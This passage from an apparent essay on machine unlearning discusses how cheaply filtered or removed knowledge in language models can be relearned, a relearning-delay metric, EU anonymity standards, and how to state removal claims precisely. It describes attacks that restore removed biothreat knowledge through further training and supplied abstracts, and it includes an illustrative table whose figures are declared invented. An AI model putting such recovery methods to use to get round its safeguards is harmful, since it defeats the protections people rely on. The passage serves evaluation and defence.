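The effort needed for relearning also differs from the slowdown that filtering causes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, and reported a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. This doesn't mean that an attacker has to repeat most of the original training. When Glarou and Jaggi used the same kind of filtering on their 1-billion-parameter model, training on 0.23 million tokens of medical text undid its effect on prediction error.

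Even the largest relearning test costs little in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* costs less than 100 dollars and that recovering their largest protein model costs 47 to 79 dollars. The *Deep Ignorance* estimate assumes that 10,000 training steps restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the models resisted that much training, so full recovery may cost more. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. A claim about dangerous knowledge should therefore state what data the testers used as well as how long they trained.

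A removal claim should also state how hard the testers tried to restore the removed knowledge, because a single untuned attempt can make any removal look durable. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate and schedule that restored each model fastest, as a competent attacker would.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose combining the whole course of relearning into one number. They tested it on models that classify or generate images. At each step they take the model's error on the forgotten data, subtract the error it will have once it has fully relearned them, and add up the differences:

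$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left(\text{error}_t-\text{error}_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Summing the excess error over the relearning steps gives a delay score that, unlike a time in seconds, doesn't depend on the computer. But a high starting error can produce a high score by itself. Suppose one model's excess error falls steadily from 0.9 to zero in 10 steps and another's falls from 0.3 to zero in 30. Their delays are 4.95 and 4.65, so the model that relearned three times as fast scores slightly better. Publishing the error at each step, next to the same curve for a reference model, would avoid this problem.

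### What European law treats as a realistic attempt

A developer still has to decide how much effort is enough. For personal data in Europe, a legal starting point is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The opinion covers when an AI model counts as anonymous, so that data protection law no longer applies to the model itself. It must be very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The General Data Protection Regulation lists cost, time and available technology among the factors that determine which means are reasonably likely.

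This test requires all three parts of a tested range: access paths (extraction and queries), effort (cost and time), and enough sensitivity to show that a leak is very unlikely. The opinion sets no maximum leak rate, and a sensible maximum depends on how often people will ask. If a fact leaks in 1 per cent of answers and users ask about it 10,000 times, it will leak about 100 times.

The standard is also different for published weights than for a model behind a website. Once anyone can download the model, a training run that costs 50 dollars is a realistic attack. But anyone who trains it on someone's private records must already have them, so the more relevant relearning test for privacy uses other text.

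Meeting this standard for one person would not make the whole model anonymous, and the opinion doesn't say that unlearning satisfies a request for erasure. It does suggest what evidence a regulator might want. Kang and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures how well a method meets its goals, from verification, which aims to certify removal with a bounded guarantee. A limit based on 300 clean samples is a bounded guarantee, but it covers only the question the tester asked, not other wordings or attacks.

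### Weak and well-specified claims

The table compares two ways of claiming removal in each of three cases. All the figures in it are invented.

| Case | Weak claim | Well-specified claim |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's diagnosis, in a model available only through a website | The model has forgotten the diagnosis. | We asked 20 questions about it in three languages and sampled 300 answers to each version with top-*p* at 1. None revealed the diagnosis. With 95% confidence, no version leaks in more than 2.4% of answers. |
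| A copyrighted novel, in a model available only through a website | We have removed the book. | We gave the model the openings of 3,000 passages chosen at random and sampled one continuation of each. None copied more than 50 words in a row. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of such continuations do. The model can still discuss the plot. |
| Knowledge of biological threats, in a model with published weights | The model can't help anyone build a weapon. | We trained the model on 300 million tokens of related text over 10,000 steps, using the best of five learning rates. Its accuracy on questions about other material stayed within the range of three models trained on filtered data and then given the same training. |

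The test for the private fact needs many answers to each question, because one wording that leaks the fact is enough to harm the patient. The limit is 2.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent because it has to hold for all 60 versions at once. The claim doesn't cover membership inference, which needs a separate test if the developer promised to hide that the patient's record was in the training data.

For the novel, testing one continuation of each of many passages is more informative, because the publisher wants to know how much of the book the model reproduces. But a random sample will contain few of the most famous passages, which models are more likely to have memorised because other websites quote them. The developer should test those passages separately and report the result alongside the average.

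The claim about biological threats covers further training but not a user who pastes a scientific paper into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested the second case with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract. A model can therefore pass a test of each attack alone and still fail when an attacker combines them.

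A developer could make a precise but misleading claim by testing only the paths on which the model does well. The number of samples would look impressive, but the important attack would be missing. This is harder if the developer chooses the paths before seeing any results, based on what it promised and how people can access the model. The developer should also name any obvious path that nobody tested.

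### Keeping the model for later tests

A claim should also include a date, because methods of recovery improve while the weights stay the same. The Harry Potter model's developers presented their work in 2023. The model was still available a year later, so Scholten and colleagues could sample its answers and find what greedy decoding had missed. They could not have done this with only a written report of the earlier tests.

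If a developer keeps a copy, or checkpoint, of every unlearned model it releases, those models can be re-tested later, just as Olympic athletes' stored urine samples can. A checkpoint is easier to keep than urine because an intact file doesn't degrade, anyone can copy it exactly, and testing doesn't use it up. To make later results comparable, the developer should also keep the questions, the sampling settings, the rules for judging answers and the reference model's scores.

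Keeping the original model is harder to justify. It would let testers measure how much knowledge a new attack restores, but it still contains the data the developer promised to remove. Recording its scores before deleting it would preserve most of the comparison. Keeping the test questions poses the same problem, because a list of questions and answers about a patient's diagnosis contains the diagnosis. The patient or an independent auditor could hold that list and run the tests when new methods appear.

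A company's options after a failed re-test depend on how people access the model. If the company runs it behind a website, it can repeat the unlearning or replace the model the same day. If it has published the weights, it can warn people and publish a better version, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
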